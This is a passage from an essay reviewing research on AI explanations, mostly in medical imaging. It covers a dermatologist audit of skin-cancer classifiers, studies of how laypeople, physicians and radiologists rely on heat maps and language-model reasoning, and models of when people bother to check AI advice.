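
Sometimes the reader needs only knowledge so common that people don't notice they are using it, such as knowing that the header words "Posting" and "Host" in a message have nothing to do with religion. Learning more about religion would not make those words relevant. Skin lesions and X-rays require more specialized knowledge. Most people have no names for the patterns of pigment in a mole, and details that look irrelevant to them may matter. For example, hair near a mole may show a dermatologist where on the body the mole is.

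### Knowledge of the subject, the data and the method

Most obviously, the reader has to know the subject. *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, by DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, describes a melanoma, a form of skin cancer, that a classifier called ModelDerm took for a harmless growth, partly because the lesion had dark pigment. Dermatologists treat darker pigment as a sign of melanoma, so the classifier had counted it as evidence for the wrong diagnosis. A layperson would probably miss the mistake, since a program that judges moles ought to consider their pigment.

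A reader can know the subject well and still miss a fault that comes from how the data was collected. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, trained a network to recognise ten species of bird. They chose the training pictures so that every picture of a Gila woodpecker contained a cactus and no other picture did. Gila woodpeckers live in deserts, so an ornithologist who saw the cactus highlighted might accept it as a reasonable clue to habitat. She would have to know how the researchers chose the pictures to suspect that the network had learned to recognise cacti rather than the bird. The asthma case required the same kind of knowledge.

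The reader also has to know what the explanation method can and cannot show. When DeGrave and colleagues applied three heat-map methods to one skin classifier, they learned only that it might be focusing on the lesion, and perhaps not always. The classifier also responded to how dark the whole picture was and how cool its colours were. A reader who took a bright patch over the lesion as proof that the classifier was judging the lesion would miss these other influences.

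In *More than skin deep* (2024), from the University of Washington's Allen School, Su-In Lee, who co-led the project, says that heat maps are good enough for many purposes, but not for features that overlap or consist of texture and tone. Heat maps are nevertheless common in dermatology. *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools*, a systematic review, found 26 papers that explained the output of skin-cancer programs. Seventeen of them used image-based explanations, most often Grad-CAM.

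Few people have all three kinds of knowledge. A dermatologist may never have heard of Grad-CAM, a developer may not know what a pigment network is, and both may be unaware of who took the training pictures or with what camera.

### Two dermatologists audit five classifiers

DeGrave's group dealt with this by having a program produce the explanations and dermatologists describe what they saw in them. The group examined five classifiers that distinguish melanomas from harmless growths that resemble them. Two came from smartphone apps, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection. DeepDerm and ModelDerm came from academic research, and the fifth, SIIM-ISIC, was modeled on the winner of a 2020 competition.

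For each classifier f, the researchers trained a network G to alter a picture x until the classifier gave a chosen output. They divided the classifier's output range into ten equal bins, numbered c = 0 to 9, and trained G so that

f(G(x, c)) ≈ c/10 + 0.05

A request for bin 0 therefore produces a version to which the classifier assigns a very low probability of malignancy, and a request for bin 9 produces one with a very high probability. G was also trained to make the pictures look realistic and to turn an altered picture back into something close to the original. In the earlier COVID-19 work, the generating networks had learned the differences between two groups of X-rays, whether or not the detectors used those differences. Here the classifier is part of the training, so the changes should affect its output.

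The details of that training can make an explanation misleading. In the original version of the technique, a second network compared each altered picture with real pictures that had received the same prediction. The researchers tested this with a classifier trained on pictures without a red dot in the corner, but they trained the generator on pictures in which every melanoma had one. The generator learned to alter the dot. A reader would have concluded that the classifier relied on red dots, when it almost certainly did not, and knowing dermatology would not have helped them spot the mistake. After the researchers changed the second network to compare altered pictures with real pictures of any kind, the generator no longer altered the dot.

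Two board-certified dermatologists on the research team, each with six years of experience, then examined pairs of altered pictures. Each pair showed the same lesion in two versions, one that a classifier labeled benign and one that it labeled malignant. The dermatologists didn't know which version had which label, or which classifier a pair came from. They first said which picture looked more like a melanoma, then recorded every difference they noticed. For the first 100 pairs they described the differences in their own words, and the team turned these descriptions into a list of options for the rest.

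The audit used 100 pictures taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument that shows deeper layers of the skin, and 92 ordinary photographs. With five classifiers, this made 960 pairs. A set of 20 pairs took about half an hour, so each dermatologist needed roughly 24 hours.

| Feature | Effect on the classifiers | What dermatologists make of it |
|---|---|---|
| Darker pigment in the lesion | Towards melanoma, except for ModelDerm on dermatoscope pictures | A sign of melanoma |
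| More colours in the lesion | Usually towards melanoma | A sign of melanoma |
| Blue-white veil over the lesion | Towards melanoma, mainly for SIIM-ISIC | A specific sign of melanoma |
| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | Either way, depending on the classifier | Debatable, since they may reflect age or exposure to the sun |
| Hair on the surrounding skin | Usually towards benign in dermatoscope pictures, sometimes towards melanoma in photographs | Debatable, since it may show where the lesion is |
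| Pinker skin across the picture | Either way, depending on the classifier | Almost certainly an effect of lighting or colour balance |

Darker pigment was the most common difference for every classifier, and the dermatologists noted it in most pairs. All five classifiers therefore relied partly on a medically sensible feature. ModelDerm's reversal probably occurred because its developers had trained it only on ordinary photographs.

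The researchers could check the finding about pinkness directly, since software can change a picture's colour without changing anything else. They shifted the colour of 20,260 dermatoscope pictures and recorded the classifiers' outputs. Making the pictures pinker moved DeepDerm's outputs towards benign and Scanoma's towards malignant, as the dermatologists' notes had indicated. No reliable tool could add or remove a pigment network in the same way, so the researchers did not test most of the other findings like this.

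The dermatologists also often noted darker background skin in the malignant versions, especially for SIIM-ISIC, whose training pictures showed only light skin. The classifier could be treating dark skin itself as a sign of cancer, or it could be reacting to dim lighting. The altered pictures can't show which, but either would be worrying for patients with dark skin.

The counts record how often a difference was visible, so they are only a rough guide to how strongly a feature affects a classifier. The dermatologists could miss a subtle change that has a large effect. DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge that people may overlook patterns for which they have no concept.

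### Lay people and physicians

The dermatologists in the audit had hours to compare pictures and were not diagnosing a patient. In practice, a person usually sees one explanation next to one prediction. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared how people with different amounts of medical knowledge handle that situation in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, the preprint of a study that *Nature Medicine* published on 4 August 2026.

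In one experiment, 623 people without medical training decided whether each of 12 pictures showed a melanoma or an ordinary mole. The AI was right about ten of them. The other experiment gave 153 primary care physicians a much harder task, which was to type up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 pictures from a set covering 34 skin conditions. The AI was right about 79% of the time on average. Both experiments balanced the pictures between light and dark skin.

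The researchers assigned each participant at random to one of four kinds of advice:

- the AI's prediction and its confidence, with no explanation
- a Grad-CAM heat map
- similar pictures with the same diagnosis
- reasons written by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images

Some participants made their own decision before seeing the advice, and others saw the advice first.

The AI raised the lay participants' accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table gives the change in percentage points for each kind of advice.

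| Advice | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar pictures | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The rows rank in the same order in every column. Explanations that helped participants more when the AI was right also harmed them more when it was wrong. People who could tell good reasons from bad ones would have gained in the first column without losing more in the second. These participants instead seem to have followed the AI more often when it came with an explanation, and most often when the explanation was in fluent prose.

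Written reasons do well in the overall column because the AI was right in ten of the twelve cases. Compared with the prediction alone, they raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same for a less accurate AI, written reasons would no longer help overall once its accuracy fell below 6.5/(4.8 + 6.5), or about 58%. Even above that level, people who receive a wrong prediction are worse off with the explanation than without it. The four kinds of advice did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, but the larger loss from written reasons when the AI was wrong was statistically significant (p = 0.035).

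One picture showed a mole that was abnormal but not a melanoma. The AI called it a melanoma, and GPT-4V gave supporting reasons, including that the two halves of the mole had different shapes. Asymmetry is a real warning sign of melanoma, and the mole did look irregular. Xu and colleagues found that the written reasons rarely included made-up features. More often, they cited genuine criteria that the picture met only partly or unclearly. A layperson who knows that asymmetry is a warning sign, but not how asymmetrical a harmless mole can be, has no basis for objecting to that reason.

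Without help, the physicians named the right condition first in only 11.5% of cases, and the AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that they did best when they saw only the prediction, which raised their accuracy by 25.8 points, compared with 17.7 points with written reasons. The 8.1-point difference is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 20.7 points worse with written reasons to 4.4 points better (p = 0.268). The study therefore gives no sign that explanations improved the physicians' accuracy, and only weak evidence that written reasons reduced it.

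Wrong predictions hardly lowered the physicians' accuracy, whatever explanation came with them. The researchers conclude that medical expertise protected the physicians. That is plausible, but the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could not fall much. Accuracy stays the same when a physician who would have been wrong anyway adopts a different wrong diagnosis from the AI.

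The researchers also gave the task to 320 medical students to compare levels of training. More of the students than of the physicians were what the paper calls deferential, meaning that they never gave a right answer when the AI was wrong. This measure has a similar weakness, because it can't distinguish someone who follows the AI from someone who doesn't know the answer. A physician who ignored the AI and had an 11.5% chance of being right on each case would have a 78% chance of getting two such cases wrong and being counted as deferential. The definition also makes it unsurprising that deferential participants had been less accurate before they saw the AI's advice.

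Written reasons did help physicians judge when they were likely to be right. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with written reasons and 0.08 without the AI. But Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians deferred more to the AI if they saw its answer before forming their own. With written reasons, the share of deferential physicians was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's answer first. Final accuracy was about the same in either order.

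All participants judged pictures without a patient's history or a physical examination, and the prompt given to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone. Specialists may get more from explanations than primary care physicians. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on harmless lesions) of 79.9% with an AI's predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations added. With the explanations, 34 of the dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 did not change.

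### People who build models

Developers know how models behave, so they might read explanations well even in an unfamiliar subject. Balayn and colleagues first interviewed practitioners about how they look for faults in image classifiers. They then asked 18 people with machine-learning experience to spend an hour examining the bird classifier and decide whether a company could use it. Seven had at least four years' experience with image models, and six had built at most one.

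The researchers had planted several faults besides the cactus. For example, the training pictures of pine grosbeaks showed the red males but not the yellow females. Participants could look at heat maps, read lists of the features the network seemed to use for each species, and search for pictures containing a particular feature. They could also consult a page of expert knowledge about which features were relevant to each bird.

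About two-thirds of the participants identified faults, and they often suggested sensible remedies, such as splitting male and female grosbeaks into separate classes. But every participant had the explanations, so the experiment can't show how many faults they would have found without them. After the participants had explored on their own, the researchers also prompted them to discuss four particular failures.

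The participants concentrated on pictures the network got wrong and, unless given a hint, did not consider that a correct prediction might rest on a bad feature. Some wrongly assumed that whatever the heat map highlighted in a correctly classified picture must be a proper feature, and they dismissed the features highlighted in misclassified pictures as irrelevant. Someone who reasons this way will miss a shortcut that produces correct predictions. One participant decided after a few pictures that the network relied too much on colour, found more pictures that seemed to confirm this, and stopped looking for anything else.

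Only two of the 18 asked how the program had computed the heat maps, and none considered that the highlighted pixels might be partly noise. Four questioned the lists of features, which came from crowd workers' descriptions of the highlighted areas. An entry such as "wing" therefore didn't establish whether the network had used the wing's colour, texture or shape. Balayn and colleagues connect this with a 2020 study of data scientists' use of interpretability tools. In that study, Kaur and colleagues described a similar misuse of explanations, in which people glance at an explanation, see that it seems to confirm what they already think, and accept it.

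Experience with image models generally helped participants find faults, but three of the most experienced found fewer than two because they did not want to examine the network's features at all.

### Where experts go wrong

Experts on the subject don't always agree about whether an explanation is good. Three dermatologists rated the explanations in Xu's study for correctness and for how much they would help with a diagnosis. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

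κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where P is the observed rate of agreement and Pₑ is the rate that chance would produce. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance gives 0. The values were 0.42 for correctness and 0.37 for helpfulness. If chance alone would produce agreement 30% of the time, a kappa of 0.42 means that two raters agreed about 59% of the time. Some of this may reflect the five-point scale, on which a 3 and a 4 count as disagreement. Still, a hospital that relies on one dermatologist's opinion of an explanation might get a different verdict from the next.

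Experts may also be too ready to accept a reason that sounds like their own. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports that explanations closely resembling those of dermatologists increased dermatologists' trust in a program and confidence in their own diagnoses. But resemblance is poor evidence that a program deserves more trust. In the audit by DeGrave and colleagues, Scanoma agreed best with the dermatologists about which altered pictures looked malignant, although other classifiers were more accurate and Scanoma had the pink-tint problem.

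The opposite mistake is to reject a reason because it is unfamiliar. Brown spots on the surrounding skin are not in any established guideline for diagnosing melanoma. But they can indicate years of exposure to the sun, which is a risk factor, so a classifier that uses them may have found something useful, or it may have picked up a difference between the clinics that supplied the pictures. A dermatologist can't tell which from the explanation alone. It is more honest to record such a feature as unresolved, as DeGrave and colleagues did, until somebody has tested it on pictures from other clinics.

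### Listing implausible features before training

Some of these mistakes arise because people judge a feature only after seeing that the model uses it, when it is easy to invent a justification. An alternative is to ask experts beforehand which features should matter. The page of expert knowledge in the bird study listed such features, although participants consulted it after training. Some practitioners told Balayn and colleagues that a team should understand the subject before looking at the model.

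This is quick and worth doing for tables of named measurements. A doctor can cross out the patient's ID number in seconds, without an explanation method. Writing the list first also commits her to a standard, much as physicians in Xu's study were less deferential if they made their own diagnosis first.

Features are harder to list in advance for images than for tables, because images have no named columns such as "colour balance". DeGrave and colleagues deliberately avoided a fixed list of features so that the dermatologists could report anything they noticed. A dermatologist asked in advance probably wouldn't have thought to list skin grooves or a pink tint. Crossing out a feature also doesn't remove the information if the model can recover it from elsewhere, as with the hospital in the pneumonia X-rays.

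Checking the model against a list of relevant features would also miss ModelDerm's error, because pigment belongs on that list. As with asthma, experts would have to write down a relationship, such as "darker pigment should not make melanoma less likely", which developers can check against the model's behaviour.

A list is useful only if people consult it. Two participants in the bird study worked out why the network confused two woodpeckers, but didn't look up the grosbeak and so missed the difference between males and females. Several participants wanted software to compare the explanations with the expert page automatically. Balayn and colleagues advise against extensive automation, because a feature's relevance can be ambiguous. Their example is the cactus, which a program would have to classify as either relevant or irrelevant.

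### Language models in place of experts

Twenty-four hours of a dermatologist's time is expensive, but a language model trained on a great deal of dermatology text could propose features for the list or judge the ones that an explanation reveals. Using it to make suggestions carries little risk if somebody tests them afterwards, as UNMASK does with edited texts.

In Xu's study, the researchers gave GPT-4V the classifier's diagnosis and asked it to explain why the classifier had reached it. GPT-4V gave plausible reasons even when the diagnosis was wrong. It had been asked to explain rather than to object, so this doesn't show that a language model can't recognise a bad reason. GPT-4V also dates from 2023, and newer models may do better. Still, the result is a good reason not to tell a language model what the classifier decided before asking for its opinion. The dermatologists in the audit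 didn't know which picture the classifier had called malignant, and a language model in their role shouldn't know either. Researchers could then measure how often it agrees with several dermatologists, and compare that with how often the dermatologists agree with one another.

Even a language model that matched the dermatologists would supply only knowledge of dermatology. Somebody would still have to record facts about the data, such as that one clinic photographed its melanomas under warmer lights, and include them in the prompt.

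## Do explanations lead people to trust the right predictions?

A doctor who recognises a bad reason helps her patient only if she then relies less on the prediction. This is premise 4, and researchers can test it by recording what people decide when the AI is right and when it is wrong. People judged whole models in Adebayo's studies, but in most experiments on reliance they decide one case at a time, as a doctor does.

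### Two rates

Suppose an AI program advises someone on a series of yes-or-no questions and is right in a share p of them. Let a be the share of right advice that she follows, and r the share of wrong advice that she rejects. If she rejects a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question, she gives the right one, so her accuracy is

p · a + (1 − p) · r

Her reliance is appropriate if both a and r are high. Her average accuracy can rise while one of them falls, as in this example with invented numbers.

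| | Follows right advice | Rejects wrong advice | Accuracy if the AI is right 80% of the time | Accuracy if the AI is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 85% | 60% | 80% | 75% |
| With explanations | 95% | 40% | 84% | 73% |

The explanations made this person worse at telling right advice from wrong. Without them, she follows right advice 45 percentage points more often than wrong advice (85% against 40%). With them, the gap is only 35 points (95% against 60%). She still makes more correct decisions with explanations as long as the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time, because most of the advice is then worth following. In an experiment that reported only her overall accuracy, 80% without explanations and 84% with them, the explanations would look like a success.

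Both rates also include cases in which the person would have given the same answer without any advice. To measure the influence of the advice itself, researchers can ask for an estimate before and after it. If u₁ is the first estimate, u₂ the final one and m the model's prediction, the weight of advice is

|u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

It is 1 for someone who adopts the model's prediction and 0.5 for someone who moves halfway towards it.

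### Apartment prices and beer reviews

An early test used a model that people could read in full, so the explanation was necessarily faithful. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments. Everyone who had the model's help saw the same predictions. Some also saw the formula behind them, which used either two or eight features and added, for example, $350,000 for each bathroom.

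People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions. But on ordinary apartments they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature model. The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the formula's price for it was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who could not, although they could see the weight for bathrooms. A second experiment with 750 new participants gave the same result.

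The researchers suspected that the extra numbers had distracted people from the odd apartment. In their third experiment, participants estimated every price before they knew there was a model, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference. In the fourth, some participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The formula again made participants worse at correcting the price if they hadn't seen the warning, but it made no significant difference if they had.

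Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested post hoc explanations in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* They had noticed that earlier successes came from tasks in which the AI was much more accurate than people. In one study of deceptive hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. In such a task, anything that persuades people to follow the AI will raise their accuracy, even if it doesn't help them judge the AI's advice.

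Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Workers judging reviews earned an extra bonus only if they were more than 90% accurate, so they could not earn it by copying the AI.

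One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence, meaning its estimate of the probability that it was right. Other groups also saw explanations. For the reviews, these were words highlighted by LIME or phrases chosen by one of the researchers. On the beer reviews, people were 82% accurate alone, 89% with the answer and confidence, and 88% when LIME's highlights for that answer were added. Adding explanations to the answer and confidence did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the three tasks.

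Explanations of the AI's answer tended to raise people's accuracy when the AI was right, but lowered it on the beer reviews and the logic questions when the AI was wrong. The logic questions show that these effects depend little on the model's real reasons. A researcher had prepared a short supporting argument for every possible answer, so even a wrong answer came with a reasonable-sounding argument unrelated to how the AI had reached it.

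The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about one of them, explaining its answer raised accuracy by 5% compared with showing its confidence alone. Most people could judge these reviews correctly without help. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people learned to rely on the AI less after seeing it make several obvious mistakes.

### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested premise 4 more directly in a 2023 study in the medical journal *JAMA*. They showed clinicians a model whose predictions relied on a bad reason, together with a heat map that made the reason visible.

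The medical news site The Hospitalist describes the design. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states each read nine cases of acute respiratory failure. Each case included the patient's symptoms, physical examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The clinicians made separate judgments of whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They had no AI help on the first two cases, which gave a baseline accuracy of 73%. The next six came with an AI's predictions, and the last with advice from an imaginary colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to see heat maps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

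Some of the predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Its heat map highlighted bones, whose density reveals age, instead of the lungs. The table gives the change from the baseline in percentage points.

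| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Even with the heat maps, the biased predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 9.1 points. Their accuracy would have stayed near 73% if they had noticed the bad reasons and ignored those predictions. Healthcare Dive reports that adding the heat maps improved accuracy by 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice that the biased models relied on irrelevant areas, and was surprised that the heat maps made so little difference.

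The accuracy figures don't show which premise failed. Some clinicians may not have recognised the bad reason (a failure of premise 3). A glow over the collarbones may look like noise to them, and the picture has no label saying that the model was estimating the patient's age. Others may have recognised the bad reason and used the prediction anyway (a failure of premise 4). Asking each clinician what the model seemed to be using, as Ribeiro and colleagues did with the wolf classifier, would have helped to distinguish these cases.

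A clinician who rejected the bad reason could still use the symptoms, the laboratory results and the X-ray. These clinicians used that evidence better without the AI.

The result is strong evidence against relying on heat maps as a safeguard, because the researchers had made the bad reasons more obvious than usual. But it comes from an online survey, and clinicians might take more care with real patients. The heat maps did not appear to make wrong advice more harmful, unlike the written reasons that laypeople saw in Xu's dermatology study.

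Heat maps may also add little when the model is good. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and SmoothGrad heat maps. The further gain from the heat maps was not significant.

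### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (April 2026) reported a more favourable result in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case had a short description of the patient and one or two scans, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis.

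The researchers randomly assigned 24 of the radiologists to work without AI. The others received advice from GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, in one of three formats:

- a single diagnosis with little or no explanation (24 radiologists)
- a list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification (30)
- a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning (23)

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (P = 0.001). They were also 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a single diagnosis (P = 0.040) and 9.7 points more accurate than those who saw the list (P = 0.004). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped physicians identify and correct the AI's errors.

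Their data on individual decisions support only part of this conclusion. The table gives separate ranges for advice with a correct explanation and advice whose explanation contained mistakes. For the list, "followed" means the radiologist gave the first diagnosis on it.

| Format | GPT-4's accuracy | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 81% to 90% | 25% to 31% |
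| List of five | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 75% to 88% | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91% to 94% | 30% |

Radiologists rejected wrong advice much more often when they saw step-by-step reasoning than when they saw the list, but about as often as when they saw only a single diagnosis. Compared with giving a single diagnosis, reasoning step by step seems to have helped in that GPT-4 was right on 16 cases instead of 15 and the radiologists followed its correct advice more often.

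These two differences could account for most of the 7.2 points. Correct advice on one more case out of 20 could add up to 4.5 points, since about 90% of the radiologists would then get that case right. Following correct advice about three percentage points more often on 80% of the cases would add another two or three points.

The researchers checked whether GPT-4's accuracy explained the result. In a statistical model that accounted for whether its diagnoses and explanations were correct, step-by-step reasoning still did better than a single diagnosis (P = 0.016). But that advantage could come from radiologists following correct advice more often. When the researchers kept only the cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format, they found no significant effect. Radiologists were 95.8% accurate with the list and 94.0% accurate with step-by-step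 reasoning. This check isn't conclusive either, because it leaves out some of the cases in which the advice made the most difference.

The groups were small, and the 7.2-point difference has a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 14.2. After the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics, the difference was no longer significant at the 5% level (P = 0.081). Every group of radiologists did worse than GPT-4 alone, so simply following the AI more often would have raised accuracy, as in the studies that Bansal and colleagues criticised.

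### Why the dermatology result was different

In the dermatology study of August 2026, physicians who read GPT-4V's reasons were 8.1 points less accurate than those who saw only a prediction, although the estimate was very uncertain. Both studies' confidence intervals include a benefit of three points, so chance may explain part of the disagreement. The experiments also differed in several ways.

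The radiologists had an average of 13.6 years' medical experience and were judging scans, their own specialty, whereas the physicians in the dermatology study were not skin specialists.

The two studies also differed in how the reasons were generated. In the radiology study, the same language model produced the diagnosis and the reasoning, and asking it to reason may have improved the diagnosis. In the dermatology study, a separate classifier had already made the predictions, so GPT-4V's reasons could not have improved them.

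Finally, the reasons were easier to check in the radiology study than in the dermatology study. In one radiology case, GPT-4's explanation for a diagnosis of cancer that had spread from the eye was that the patient had been blind in that eye for years and had masses in her liver. The case description included both facts, so a radiologist could confirm them in seconds and then consider whether they supported the diagnosis. The dermatology cases had no patient history. A physician who read that a mole was asymmetrical had to judge the asymmetry from the photograph, which is a large part of making the diagnosis.

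Neither experiment varied these things separately, so nobody knows which mattered most. The ease of checking could plausibly explain why radiologists followed right advice more readily. It can't explain better rejection of wrong advice, because the radiologists who saw reasoning were no better at rejecting it than those who saw a single diagnosis.

### The effort of checking

If checking takes effort, people may decide that it isn't worth it. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, use this idea to predict when explanations will help. In a simple version, let q be the probability that the AI is wrong, d the probability that checking will reveal the error, V the value of avoiding it, and e the cost of the effort. Checking is worthwhile if

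q · d · V > e

If the AI is wrong in one case out of ten and checking catches half of its errors, checking changes the outcome in only one case out of twenty. Someone with a long list of cases might sensibly skip most of the explanations. An explanation can change that decision by making errors easier to find, so that checking catches more of them or takes less effort.

The experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues fit this account. When a task was hard to do alone, people who saw explanations used them and followed wrong advice less often than people who saw only predictions. Over-reliance increased when the explanations were harder to understand and decreased when people could earn a bonus for doing the task properly. The researchers conclude that over-reliance is at least partly a strategic choice.

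In 2023, Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, who both worked on the beer-review study, argued that an explanation improves decisions to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's answer. Suppose a program predicts that a maze has a route to the exit. If it draws the route, people can check the answer by tracing the line, which is much easier than solving the maze. If it only highlights the parts of the maze that influenced its answer, people still have to solve the maze themselves.

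Most of the explanations in these experiments are like the highlighted maze. A heat map over the lungs isn't enough to show that the patient has pneumonia, nor is a highlighted phrase enough to show that a whole review is positive. But if a program reports a drug allergy and points to the relevant line in the patient's record, the doctor can verify the claim by reading that line.

The two accounts are compatible, because an explanation that helps people verify an answer also makes checking easier and more effective. But they suggest different remedies when explanations fail. If people could check but don't bother, a bonus or more time may help. If they can't use the explanation to verify the answer, it is better to put extra effort into examining the case itself. The book reviews fit this, since people were best at rejecting the AI's mistakes where most of them could see the right answer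 unaided. Jabbour's clinicians are a harder case, because a heat map over the bones was easy to inspect but gave no direct evidence about whether the patient had pneumonia.

### How closely people read explanations

People often spend very little time on explanations. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict whether university students would finish their studies or drop out. Participants made their own choice, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. Each group saw the suggestion with highlighted data, a bar chart, a written explanation or no explanation. The analysis included 283 people, who each judged 15 students.

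The researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer inside one explanation. Of the people who saw it, 87% did not follow the instruction. In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's advice.

The hidden instruction makes people look more careless than they were, because it appeared in the easiest case. All of them had already chosen the right answer and the AI agreed, so they had little reason to read further. Participants spent about half as long on the advice when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed, as the cost-benefit account predicts. They did not ignore the advice, since their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after they saw it, close to the AI's 73%. But people who check explanations mainly when they disagree with the AI will miss the mistakes they share with it.

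The AI's confidence may influence decisions more than its explanations do. Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, combined data from 242 people who had judged loan or job applications. When the AI was right, high confidence nearly tripled the odds that the person's decision was right too. An explanation of the individual prediction raised the odds by 46% compared with a general description of the model. Some of the confidence effect may arise because applications that get high-confidence predictions are probably easier for people to judge.

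When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, the effect of explanations depended on how much people reported enjoying hard thinking. Among those who reported enjoying it less, explaining the individual prediction reduced the share who copied the wrong answer from roughly 28% to 11%. Among those who reported enjoying it more, it increased the share from 17% to about 24%. The result was barely significant (p = 0.041) and based on only 133 decisions, so it needs repeating before anyone designs a program around it. It suggests that even people who are willing to think hard can find a wrong explanation persuasive.

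### Other ways to help with a single decision

One alternative is to ask people for their own answer before they see the AI's. This seems to have helped with the apartment prices, and Spillner and colleagues summarise three earlier studies with similar results. Fogliato and colleagues found that people who answered first agreed with the AI less often. Green and Chen found that answering first improved performance. Buçinca and colleagues tested several ways of making people think before accepting advice, including this one. These methods reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, although participants liked them less.

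Answering first may also make people reject good advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions made doctors more accurate if they came before the doctors had formed a hypothesis, but helped little afterwards. If answering first reversed the effect of explanations in the invented example, a would fall from 95% to 85% and r would rise from 40% to 60%. Accuracy would then improve only if the AI was right less than two-thirds of the time. Even with a more accurate AI, a hospital might still want doctors to answer first if following a wrong diagnosis does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

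Showing the AI's confidence is simpler than explaining its predictions, and in Bansal's experiments it was enough to make people working with the AI more accurate than either people or the AI alone. Confidence is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that predictions made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. The language model that judged the reviews was poorly calibrated, so the researchers corrected its confidence scores using labelled data.

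That correction can't reveal a shortcut that works equally well in the labelled data, such as the source tag on the horse pictures, so confidence helps least with the faults that explanations were supposed to expose.

Bansal and colleagues also tested a program that highlighted the evidence for the AI's first choice and, when the AI's confidence was low, for its second choice too. People agreed with the AI less often in those low-confidence cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly, perhaps because doubting the AI's answer did not help them find the right one.

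A program can also point out information that is useful for the decision, whether or not the model relied on it. In Chen and Talwalkar (2023), *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, professional fraud analysts made no better decisions about online purchases with LIME or Shapley values than with the model's score alone. The article also describes a document-matching experiment that stood in for finding suitable reviewers for scientific papers. Standard explanations, shown as highlights, led people to make worse decisions, although most of them thought the highlights were helpful. Highlighting the passages that the two documents had in common did not explain the model's reasoning, but it let people compare the evidence themselves, and it worked better than either the standard explanations or the score alone.

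Another option is to show how often the model was right on similar past cases. The similar pictures in Xu's experiment all shared the AI's diagnosis, so they could only support it. A record of past performance would also include the model's failures, so it could show that a model does well on some groups of people and badly on others.

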